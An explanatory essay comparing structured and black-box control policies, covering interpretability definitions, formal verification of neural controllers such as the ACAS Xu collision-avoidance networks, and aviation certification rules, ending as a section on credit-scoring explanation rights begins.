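# Interpretability and safety guarantees as reasons to prefer structured over black-box policies

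## Policies, structure, interpretability and guarantees

A policy is the rule an automated system uses to turn what it observes into an action. Thermostats, autopilots and banks' loan-approval systems all have one. When the system runs physical equipment, engineers usually call the rule a controller. People used to write nearly all policies by hand, but machine learning now produces many of them, often as a large neural network, which is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that no person chose individually. Such a network is a black-box policy, meaning that its designers did not restrict its form to make it readable or provably safe. A structured policy has a form that someone fixed in advance, such as a formula, a short program or a decision tree.

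Black-box policies often perform very well, and the designer doesn't have to work out the right rule. Regulators, engineers and operators still ask for structure in many settings, mostly because they want to understand the policy or want proof that it will never do certain things. These are different properties, although people tend to confuse them, and a policy can have one without the other, as the example of a room heater shows.

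### How a policy acts and learns

Suppose an electric heater has to keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature and whether the heater is on. (Strictly, the controller only receives an observation of the state, in this case a thermometer reading with some error in it.) The *action* is to heat or not to heat. A hand-written policy takes two lines:

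- If the heater is off and the thermometer reads below 18 °C, switch it on.
- If the heater is on and the thermometer reads 22 °C or more, switch it off.

At any other reading the heater stays as it is.

A neural network can do the same job. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) analysed one with two inputs, the temperature and the on/off mode, and two layers of ten neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The network outputs either 15 (heat) or 0 (don't heat). It has about 150 weights and constants, which is tiny by current standards.

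Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, is a common way to find such numbers. The designer defines a *reward*, a number that measures how well each step went. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that combines energy consumption with degrees outside the comfort range. The policy acts, a simulator computes the next state and the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Madrid policy trained on 200 simulated heating seasons. It then ran an underfloor system in an occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026, setting valves and water temperature every half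 hour, with no further training.

In both that house and the heated room, the policy and its environment form a *closed loop*, meaning that each action changes the next observation. This makes a policy's behavior harder to guarantee than that of, say, a program that labels photographs. A controller can respond sensibly to every reading and still let the room's temperature drift out of range if its actions take effect too late.

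### Forms of structure

Structured policies come in several forms, and the heater could have any of them.

- A formula computes the action directly: heating power equals a constant times the gap between 20 °C and the reading.
- A program can also branch, loop and store values. The two-line rule is a very small one.
- A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, usually about one variable at a time, with an action at the end of each path.
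- A point score adds up whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold: two points if the room is below 18 °C, one if somebody is home, heat at two or more.
- A constrained network is still a neural network, but its wiring rules out some behaviour. Its heating output might, for instance, be unable to rise when the temperature rises.
- A shield is a separate component around a network that overrides unsafe actions, like a cut-out that kills the power at 22.5 °C whatever the network's output.

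The last two leave most of the network as opaque as before. People choose them for safety, not to make the policy readable.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called their models interpretable without settling what the word meant. The essay is mainly about supervised learning, but its distinctions apply reasonably well to policies.

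One sense is *simulatability*, which means that a person could take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. This takes a second for the two-line rule. The heater network needs about 130 multiplications, which a patient person could do with a calculator in a morning. They would then know the output for one temperature and one mode, but would have very little idea why the network produced it.

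That missing "why" is closer to what Lipton calls *decomposability*, which means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The 18 and the 22 in the rule are temperatures that somebody picked for a reason, but the weight between the third neuron of one layer and the eighth of the next has no such explanation. Numbers that look meaningful can still be misleading. Lipton notes that in a simple weighted-sum model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

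(Lipton has a further category, algorithmic transparency, for training procedures that people understand well enough to prove things about, such as that they settle on a single answer. It concerns how a model came about, and matters less for someone who has to live with the finished policy.)

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black-box decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Manjavacas and colleagues explained their heating policy with SHAP, a technique that credits each input with a share of the output. Indoor temperature, humidity and the time of day and year mattered most, sunlight mattered more than outdoor temperature, and wind hardly mattered. This ranking is useful, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the valves will do at 21 °C on a sunny morning. SHAP also gave the occupants' temperature settings almost no importance because they stayed constant throughout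 the simulation, so someone who took the ranking at face value might conclude that changing them has no effect.

Lipton warns that methods for explaining black-box models can produce plausible but misleading accounts, particularly when their developers tune them to satisfy an audience. Some critics go further and would use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes.

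A policy is *readable* if a person can follow it line by line, even if they don't understand why it works. It is *interpretable* if a person can predict what it will do and explain why, which is a stronger condition.

A policy can be readable one decision at a time and still be too large to understand as a whole. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) presents decision trees for heating a simulated building in two cities and calls them "fully interpretable" because every question in a tree compares one variable with one threshold. The tree for Pittsburgh has 1,199 nodes and the one for Tucson has 3,291. Any single decision is easy to trace, since an evenly balanced tree of the larger size would reach a temperature setting after about eleven questions. But nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, so calling these trees interpretable is a stretch.

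Lipton had already remarked that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that "Transparency is not enough", since a transparent policy may have too many rules. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, likewise ask that a policy be compact enough to read and simulate.

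In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of interpretability measure matters, without using human subjects. They produced roughly 40,000 small policies by distillation, which means training a simple policy to imitate a complex one. They then rewrote policies of each type as plain Python with every operation spelled out. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, but when measured by file size, a small network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. File size is a crude proxy for how hard a policy is for an operator to understand, but the results suggest that it is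 too simple to call trees interpretable and networks uninterpretable. The field still hasn't settled on a definition since Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three kinds of transparency as Lipton and still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a proof that a policy meets its specification for every input in a stated range, under a stated model of the world. The specification states precisely what the policy must or must not do. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

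The heater rule shows how much a proof has to assume. In *DesCert*, a report on certifying safety-critical software, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) work through a similar thermostat, which they call "not as trivial as it might seem". The argument assumes that the thermometer is wrong by at most ε degrees, that the room warms or cools by at most ρ degrees an hour, and that the heater responds at most τ hours after the reading crosses a threshold.

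Now suppose the room is cooling. Once the true temperature is below 18 − ε, the reading must be below 18 whatever the error, so the rule calls for heat. The heater comes on within τ hours, and in that time the room loses at most ρτ degrees. The true temperature therefore never falls below 18 − ε − ρτ. It stays above 17 as long as

ε + ρτ < 1,

where the 1 is the safety margin between 17 and 18. The same reasoning applies between 22 and 23 at the top. With a thermometer good to 0.3 °C, a room that changes by at most 3 °C an hour and a delay of six minutes, the left side is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the proof goes through.

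It holds under three further assumptions. The heater must be strong enough to warm the room in any weather the model allows, and the room must not keep warming when the heater is off. The room must also start inside the range because, as Shankar and colleagues point out, a system that only heats cannot cool a room that is already too hot.

Each element of the guarantee can fail, as conditions in the Madrid house show. Manjavacas and colleagues were running a neural policy there with no proof attached, but the same conditions would have invalidated the proof for the two-line rule. Spring sunshine kept some rooms warming with their heating valves fully shut, which breaks the assumption in the model of the world about the heater being off. The wireless relays that operated the valves sometimes lost their connection, and a command could then wait until the next half-hourly decision. In the example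 above, a half-hour delay gives 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8, well over the margin. Inputs can also fall outside the assumed range. Showers taken with the bathroom door open produced jumps in humidity that the original simulation had not included.

The specification may also leave out something that people care about. "Stay between 17 and 23" does not forbid switching the heater on and off every few seconds, which wears equipment out. A property that can be proved may be weaker than it sounds. An and colleagues used software to check every endpoint of their two trees, 599 in one and 1,646 in the other, against the requirement that the setting be above the current temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. In the Tucson tree 88 endpoints failed, and the software replaced their settings with the middle of the comfort range, after which every endpoint met the requirement.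 But the requirement only concerns the direction of the correction. They estimated by sampling how likely a comfortable room is to stay comfortable, and got about 95% for both trees. An occupant who hears that the controller is "verified" will probably assume this means the room is guaranteed to stay comfortable.

It also matters whether the proof covers the policy alone or the closed loop, a distinction that *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) makes clearly. Checking a network alone means showing that no input from a given set leads to an output in an unsafe set. Antal and colleagues did this for the heater network, with the requirement that if the heater is on and the temperature is between 22 and 23 °C, the output must be "off". Their exact method passes the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, splitting the set in two wherever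 a neuron could be active for some inputs and inactive for others. Two of the resulting pieces ended at "heat", so the network provably violates the requirement, and the method can also compute exactly which inputs cause the violation. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

To show how hot the room can get, a proof must cover the physics as well as the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this by induction, using a condition that is true at the start, implies safety, and remains true after each round of network and physics. The condition then holds after any number of rounds. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) observed that much of the formal work until then had looked at networks in isolation, so it is worth checking whether the proof for a "verified" controller covers the physics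 or only the network.

### Both, either or neither

In a room that meets the assumptions, the two-line rule is interpretable and comes with a guarantee. If the same rule controls a heated concrete floor with an unknown delay, it is still interpretable but loses the guarantee. Anyone can predict that the heater will turn off at 22 °C, but the warm slab keeps giving off heat after that, so nobody can prove that the room will stop warming by 23 °C.

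The reverse combination, a guarantee for a policy that no one can interpret, is less familiar. Antal and colleagues also examined eight networks for keeping a drone hovering, and checked two properties on each. The exact method proved nine of the sixteen cases, found violations in three, and ran past a 48-hour limit on the other four. The nine proofs did not require anyone to understand the networks. They cover the networks' outputs, not the drone's flight. With an additional closed-loop proof, a network controlling a heater could give a household the same assurance as the two-line rule, while remaining as hard to understand as before.

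The heater network that Antal and colleagues analysed is not interpretable and has no safety guarantees. The same is true of the Madrid policy, and the Madrid paper calls its black-box nature a primary drawback. That policy still kept the house largely comfortable for thirteen days, but it wasn't compared side by side with an ordinary controller, so it's hard to say whether it did better than one would have. A policy with neither property may work perfectly well, but people have only its track record to go on.

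Interpretability and safety guarantees are logically independent, but structure often helps with both, which may be why people confuse them. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a simple box of inputs, and software can check the boxes one at a time. For neural networks, Kohler and colleagues found in their 2025 evaluation that proof time rose steeply as the networks grew.

### The case for black boxes

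The general argument against always insisting on structure is what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson": methods that scale with data and computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) summarises this argument and lists the usual complaints about neural policies, including poor behaviour in unfamiliar conditions and vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. But it also credits deep learning with making general-purpose robots plausible.

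Heating is a modest example of the argument. The two-line rule uses a temperature and a switch position. The Madrid policy also used sunlight, humidity, wind, the hour and the season, so in principle it could reduce the heating before the sun reached the windows. A rule that responds only once the measured temperature changes will tend to overshoot when the floor warms and cools slowly. Some studies, such as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), give their rule-based baseline the same inputs as the neural policies, but a rule that reacts only to temperature and occupancy leaves most of them unused.

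Model predictive control is a structured alternative to crude rules. It plans ahead with an explicit model of the building. Manjavacas and colleagues cite a simulation in which it cut heating demand by 18.5% against a rule-based controller, while reinforcement learning cut it by 19.1%. The black-box policy's advantage was small there, but model predictive control needs a model for each building and has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

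Restricting a policy's form does not always reduce its performance. An and colleagues' trees saved more energy in simulation than the learned controllers they were compared with. In the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, small policies almost always matched large networks on simple control tasks, and the video game Pong, with 20 state variables, needed only a fairly simple policy. But none of their small policies could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. The 2024 tree programs, with 64 nodes, matched or beat neural networks on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two simulated walking robots.

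Those trees also received the positions of the objects in each game as a list of coordinates extracted from the game's memory, so they did not have to process the image on the screen. A decision tree can easily test whether the ball is above the paddle once something has located the ball. On a robot with a camera, another neural network would most likely have to do that.

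## Aircraft collision avoidance and what certification requires

Aviation authorities ask developers to account for every piece of their flight software, though they don't generally ask whether it is interpretable. A black-box policy makes this accounting very difficult. Collision avoidance illustrates the difficulty, because researchers have spent about a decade trying to replace an enormous table with a neural network.

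### Requirements, traces and coverage

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules. Developers who follow it first write requirements that state what the software must do. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. They then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called *structural coverage*.

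The two-line heater rule would be easy to certify this way. "If the heater is off and the reading is below 18 °C, switch it on" is a requirement that traces to one line of code, and a test at 17 °C with the heater off runs that line. If the developers stopped there, a coverage tool would show that the line for switching the heater off had never run. Either they forgot a test, they forgot a requirement, or the line does something nobody asked for. Coverage is valuable mostly because it helps engineers catch this last case, unintended behaviour, without having to imagine it first.

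The required test coverage depends on the *development assurance level* (DAL), a letter from A to E that reflects the worst a failure could do. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, which is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

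The coverage measure is almost meaningless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and moves on to the next layer. Readings of 17 °C and 40 °C both run all of it, so a test at 17 °C gives complete coverage without showing how the network behaves at 40 °C.

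A requirement can also be traced only to the network as a whole. No engineer can point to the weights that implement it, or name the requirement that a particular weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, contrasts this with conventional design "done by humans for humans".

### ACAS X: a table that nobody can read

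Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when one gets too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that it often raises false alerts, which add to pilots' workload. Its intended successor is ACAS X. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice as TCAS II does, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

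The designers of ACAS X wrote a model of an encounter and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation in it, rather than writing rules for when to turn. The model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. For horizontal avoidance, the state has seven parts: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ left before they come closest, and the previous advice. The five possible actions are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

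The computer gives every action a in every state s a score:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one. When no time is left, the score depends only on how far apart the aircraft are, so the computer can fill in those entries directly. It then uses them to score the states one step earlier, and continues backwards. The computer does this long before any flight. On board, the system looks up its current state and issues the advice with the highest score.

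The raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned out the horizontal ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it was still over 2 GB and would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run. Current avionics have hundreds of megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues cite a GE Aerospace flight management computer, whose latest versions have 512 MB.

The table is a structured policy. Each number in it has a definite meaning, and a mistake in one entry affects only the situations close to it. But at four bytes per number, a 2 GB table holds about half a billion numbers, which would take almost sixteen years to read at one per second. As with the large heating trees for Pittsburgh and Tucson, a person can look up any single decision but can't read the whole policy. People can, however, read and argue about the penalties and probabilities in the model used to compute the table.

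So aviation had moved away from readable rules before it began using neural networks. The table also meets the wording of DO-178C more than its purpose. The lookup routine is a few lines of traceable code, and the requirement can be to return what the table contains. Running every line of that routine reveals little about the half a billion table entries, just as running a network's code reveals little about its weights. However, engineers can recompute each entry from the model, while they have nothing from which to recompute a weight.

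To save memory, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The early ACAS Xu prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of fifty neurons, with 13,305 weights and constants. Together the networks have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the size of the thinned-out table. But the networks only approximate the table, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

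### How Reluplex proves a property

If an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network should never output "clear of conflict". Testing can only sample the infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver built to check such requirements for all combinations at once. A solver is a program that takes a set of constraints and determines whether anything satisfies them all.

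The method searches for a violation of the desired property. It combines equations describing the network with the permitted range for each input and a condition that would violate the property, here that "clear of conflict" gets the best score. Any set of values that satisfies all of these constraints is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds throughout the range.

Most of the equations are linear, and the simplex algorithm handles linear constraints well. The obstacle is the rectifier, or ReLU, the step in each neuron that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It makes the problem non-linear, but only slightly, because each of the two cases is linear.

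A tiny network illustrates the procedure. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output y = a + b. To check that y never reaches 1.5, the solver looks for an input that gives y ≥ 1.5.

1. It starts by ignoring the rectifiers. Then x = 0, a = 1.5, b = 0 satisfies the remaining constraints.
2. It checks the rectifiers. With x = 0, a should be 0. Correcting a forces b up to 1.5 to keep y high enough, and now b is wrong.
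3. It works out bounds. Neither neuron can exceed 1, so y can't exceed 2. That still leaves room for 1.5.
4. It splits neuron a into its two cases. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, again at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, which proves the claim. One split was enough for two neurons, because fixing the sign of x also settled b.

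One ACAS Xu network has 300 rectifiers, so trying every combination of cases would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ linear problems, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex is practical because it splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. It allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits the neuron only if the repairs don't resolve them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to another type of network, notes that many neurons never need splitting.

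Katz and colleagues checked the property above on 42 networks, for an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and closing fast. It held on all of them. Of the nine other properties in the study, some failed on some networks, and some searches ran out of time. The networks were about ten times larger than earlier tools could analyse. But the computation required grows exponentially with network size, and Christensen and colleagues point out that this limits such proofs to bounded regions of the input. Nobody used Reluplex to show that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

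### Proofs about rounded numbers

The argument about the tiny network used exact arithmetic, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so a neuron that adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it would output 0 instead of 1.

Rounding errors in a sensible network are far smaller, but they can still undermine a proof in two ways. The solver may round, and so conclude that no violation exists when there is one. *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic among the implementation details crucial to its performance, so its proofs have this weakness. The network on the aircraft may also round differently from the network in the proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention such discrepancies between training computers and the smaller ones on board as a separate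 certification problem.

A tiny rounding error might reverse the order of "clear of conflict" and a turn if their scores are nearly equal, but no plausible rounding error will do so if the scores are far apart. A careful proof therefore has to bound the total rounding error and show that the gap between the scores exceeds it, or the controller has to avoid rounded arithmetic.

### From a single answer to a whole encounter

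Even an exact proof of the property would rule out only one bad output at one moment. It wouldn't establish which way the aircraft turns, whether it turns early enough, or whether the next five outputs undo the first.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no available action can prevent a crash, and the mistake that caused it may lie many steps back. To rule this out, a proof has to follow the controller and the physics together over time, as a closed loop. The usual method, *reachability analysis*, starts from the set of all possible initial states, computes every state that could come next, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If the next set also fits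 entirely inside the current one, no new states can be reached, and the system is safe indefinitely.

The sets of reachable states soon take on awkward shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler, slightly larger ones, such as boxes. This keeps the proof sound but can produce false alarms, because a box may include an unsafe state that the real system never reaches. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a controller is dangerous. Tighter boxes reduce false alarms, but no algorithm can determine for every system of this general kind whether it can reach an unsafe state.

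In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran worked backward step by step from collisions to find which earlier states could have led to them under the networks' own advice. To make this feasible, they rounded the inputs to a grid so that each network had only finitely many outputs to check. When the analysis couldn't prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounded inputs, also failed to prevent a collision.

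They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line, all of which favor the system. In one encounter that they list step by step, the advice changes from a weak right turn to a strong one as τ falls from 16 seconds to 5 and the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 1,800. Four different networks give this advice in turn, because each handles only one previous advisory and one part of the range of τ. A proof about any one of them would have covered only a few seconds of the encounter.

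This finding is compatible with the 2017 proofs, since a network can reliably avoid "clear of conflict" and still turn too late. It also doesn't show that compression always fails. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier reachability work that proved collision avoidance in the closed loop for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. But a safety proof for one set of weights doesn't apply to another, so each retrained network needs its own proof. Bak and Tran's result concerns the early networks, not the full ACAS Xu table.

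### Where verification stands in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but they still face a trade-off between completeness (the ability to settle every question they are given) and scalability. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool has both. Faster tools use looser bounds and leave some questions open, while exact tools take too long on large networks.

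Much of the recent progress comes from giving the verifier something easier to check. Christensen and colleagues study the *Safety Net*, which combines a network with a small lookup table. Engineers compare the network with the full ACAS table in advance and store the correct answer in the small table wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The system still gives correct answers with a poor network, but it needs a bigger table of corrections.

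The original study of this idea divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table in each one. A fast approximate tool checked the boxes first, and Reluplex and another exact solver handled those it couldn't decide. The study covered only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The two best networks agreed with the table about 95% and 96% of the time.

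The 2026 study covers all values of τ for the simplified systems by running the network at every point of the table's grid. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the corrections added, the horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one, enough to fit into current avionics.

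In the new study, "100% correct" means that the Safety Net agrees with the table at every grid point, whereas the older study proved agreement across whole boxes. Real aircraft are nearly always between grid points, so the new guarantee carries over only if the system first rounds its inputs to the grid. Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee collision avoidance, because the Safety Net reproduces any bad advice in the table. The state spaces in the full ACAS X standards are up to ten thousand times larger than those of the simplified systems.

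Kresse and colleagues change the controller itself so that it divides the possible states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. It learns from data much as an ordinary network does, but the finished controller is exactly equivalent to a circuit of yes/no logic, with no floating-point multiplication. Because the action is constant within each cell, the verifier no longer has to bound what hundreds of neurons might do there.

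When the closed-loop proof fails, the method works back step by step from the failure until it finds a point where a different action would have kept the system safe. It changes the action in the affected cells and leaves the rest of the controller alone, whereas retraining a network alters its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. The method repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks, ACC, Docking2D and Car2D. These are small problems, and controllers that take camera images as input will probably be harder to repair.

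Collision avoidance has been a popular test case partly because it involves few inputs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) discusses EASA's demand for evidence that no safety gaps remain anywhere in the conditions a system is meant for. One way to provide this evidence is to divide those conditions into small boxes and examine each one. With ten slices per input, five inputs produce 100,000 boxes and twenty produce 10²⁰.

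### What regulators want in place of the trace

The rules now in preparation mostly don't depend on proofs of this kind. EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*, which shifts the focus of evidence from the code to the data and the training process. Even if nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, developers can document where the data came from, show that it represents the conditions of use, and measure how well the trained network performs on data not used in training.

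Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe how the agency developed this with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and verification up the other. The partners added a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. Developers set requirements for the data, collect it, choose how to train, train the model and evaluate it on separate test data. Then they convert it for the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as it should. This second check applies directly to the rounding problem. An objective in EASA's guidance requires developers to document any transformation between the training and on-board versions and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour.

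EASA uses the *operational design domain*, a precise description of the conditions the system can handle, in place of the missing link between requirements and weights. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, quotes the agency as calling this a "proxy" for traceability. An investigator who can't find the rule behind an output can at least establish whether the system was operating within the conditions its makers had declared.

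This is weaker than a trace, and much weaker than a guarantee. EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises to new data, and such bounds are typically statistical. If a network handles a million independent test encounters without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about three in a million for encounters of the same kind. The test doesn't show which encounters might cause errors, and the bound can't be relied on for a different mix of traffic. Reluplex's result for the intruder dead ahead covers far fewer situations, but it holds for all of them, apart from possible rounding errors.

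This uncertainty probably explains why regulators keep machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B and require all others to be trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers. A neural ACAS Xu would meet the training requirement, because its networks learn from the table, but it would very likely be excluded by its level, since a wrong advisory could cause a collision.

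EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continued learning in safety-related systems. Developers may update a model only offline and through a documented change process. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

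In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue is the first to cover reinforcement learning, and it also adds symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. The concept paper isn't binding, but it shows developers what the agency is likely to want. Turning that into rules will take longer.

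The industry's own standard for machine learning is behind schedule. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) to complement DO-178C. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. As of the August 2025 draft, the first issue would go no higher than level C and would cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

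Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The agency would rather see evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. It has also preferred to start with individual applications. For example, Collins Aerospace proposed a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a modest application, at level D, in which the pilot can ignore the advice. It described the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on a way for the network to comply with existing rules, without relaxing them because it was a neural network.

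### How much explanation the rules require

EASA asks for explainability, which is different from asking for an interpretable policy. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail, but a pilot with seconds to react needs very little, and a full account of a network's calculations would distract them.

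Developers can meet the requirement in several ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention choosing a more interpretable architecture, producing heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that influenced a result, and extracting rules from a trained network. The last two are post-hoc explanations, which, as Lipton described, can be plausible but wrong. Where full insight into the model isn't achievable, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk, so an opaque network isn't excluded in principle. When EASA put its first guidance on machine learning out for comment in 2021, Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's aim for learning assurance as opening the black box "as much as practicable".

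EASA (2026) uses similar wording in a more recent paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. The agency also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself, because people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify accepting less understanding of it than of other equipment. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks in such roles, however good their test results. It is unclear whether the ACAS X table would meet the rule, since people can track its decisions but can't understand the table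 as a whole.

The June concept paper makes one concession to developers. According to mefby, a developer who can demonstrate that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. The level can't fall below a set minimum, and the reduction needs the approval of an EASA board and doesn't apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

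## Credit scoring and the right to an explanation

Loan applicants, like engineers and regulators in aviation, want an account of how a policy works. A rejected applicant can't inspect the bank's model and may suspect that it relied on incorrect facts. European and American law both entitle the applicant to an explanation, on different terms, but neither requires lenders to use a particular kind of model.

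### What European borrowers can ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

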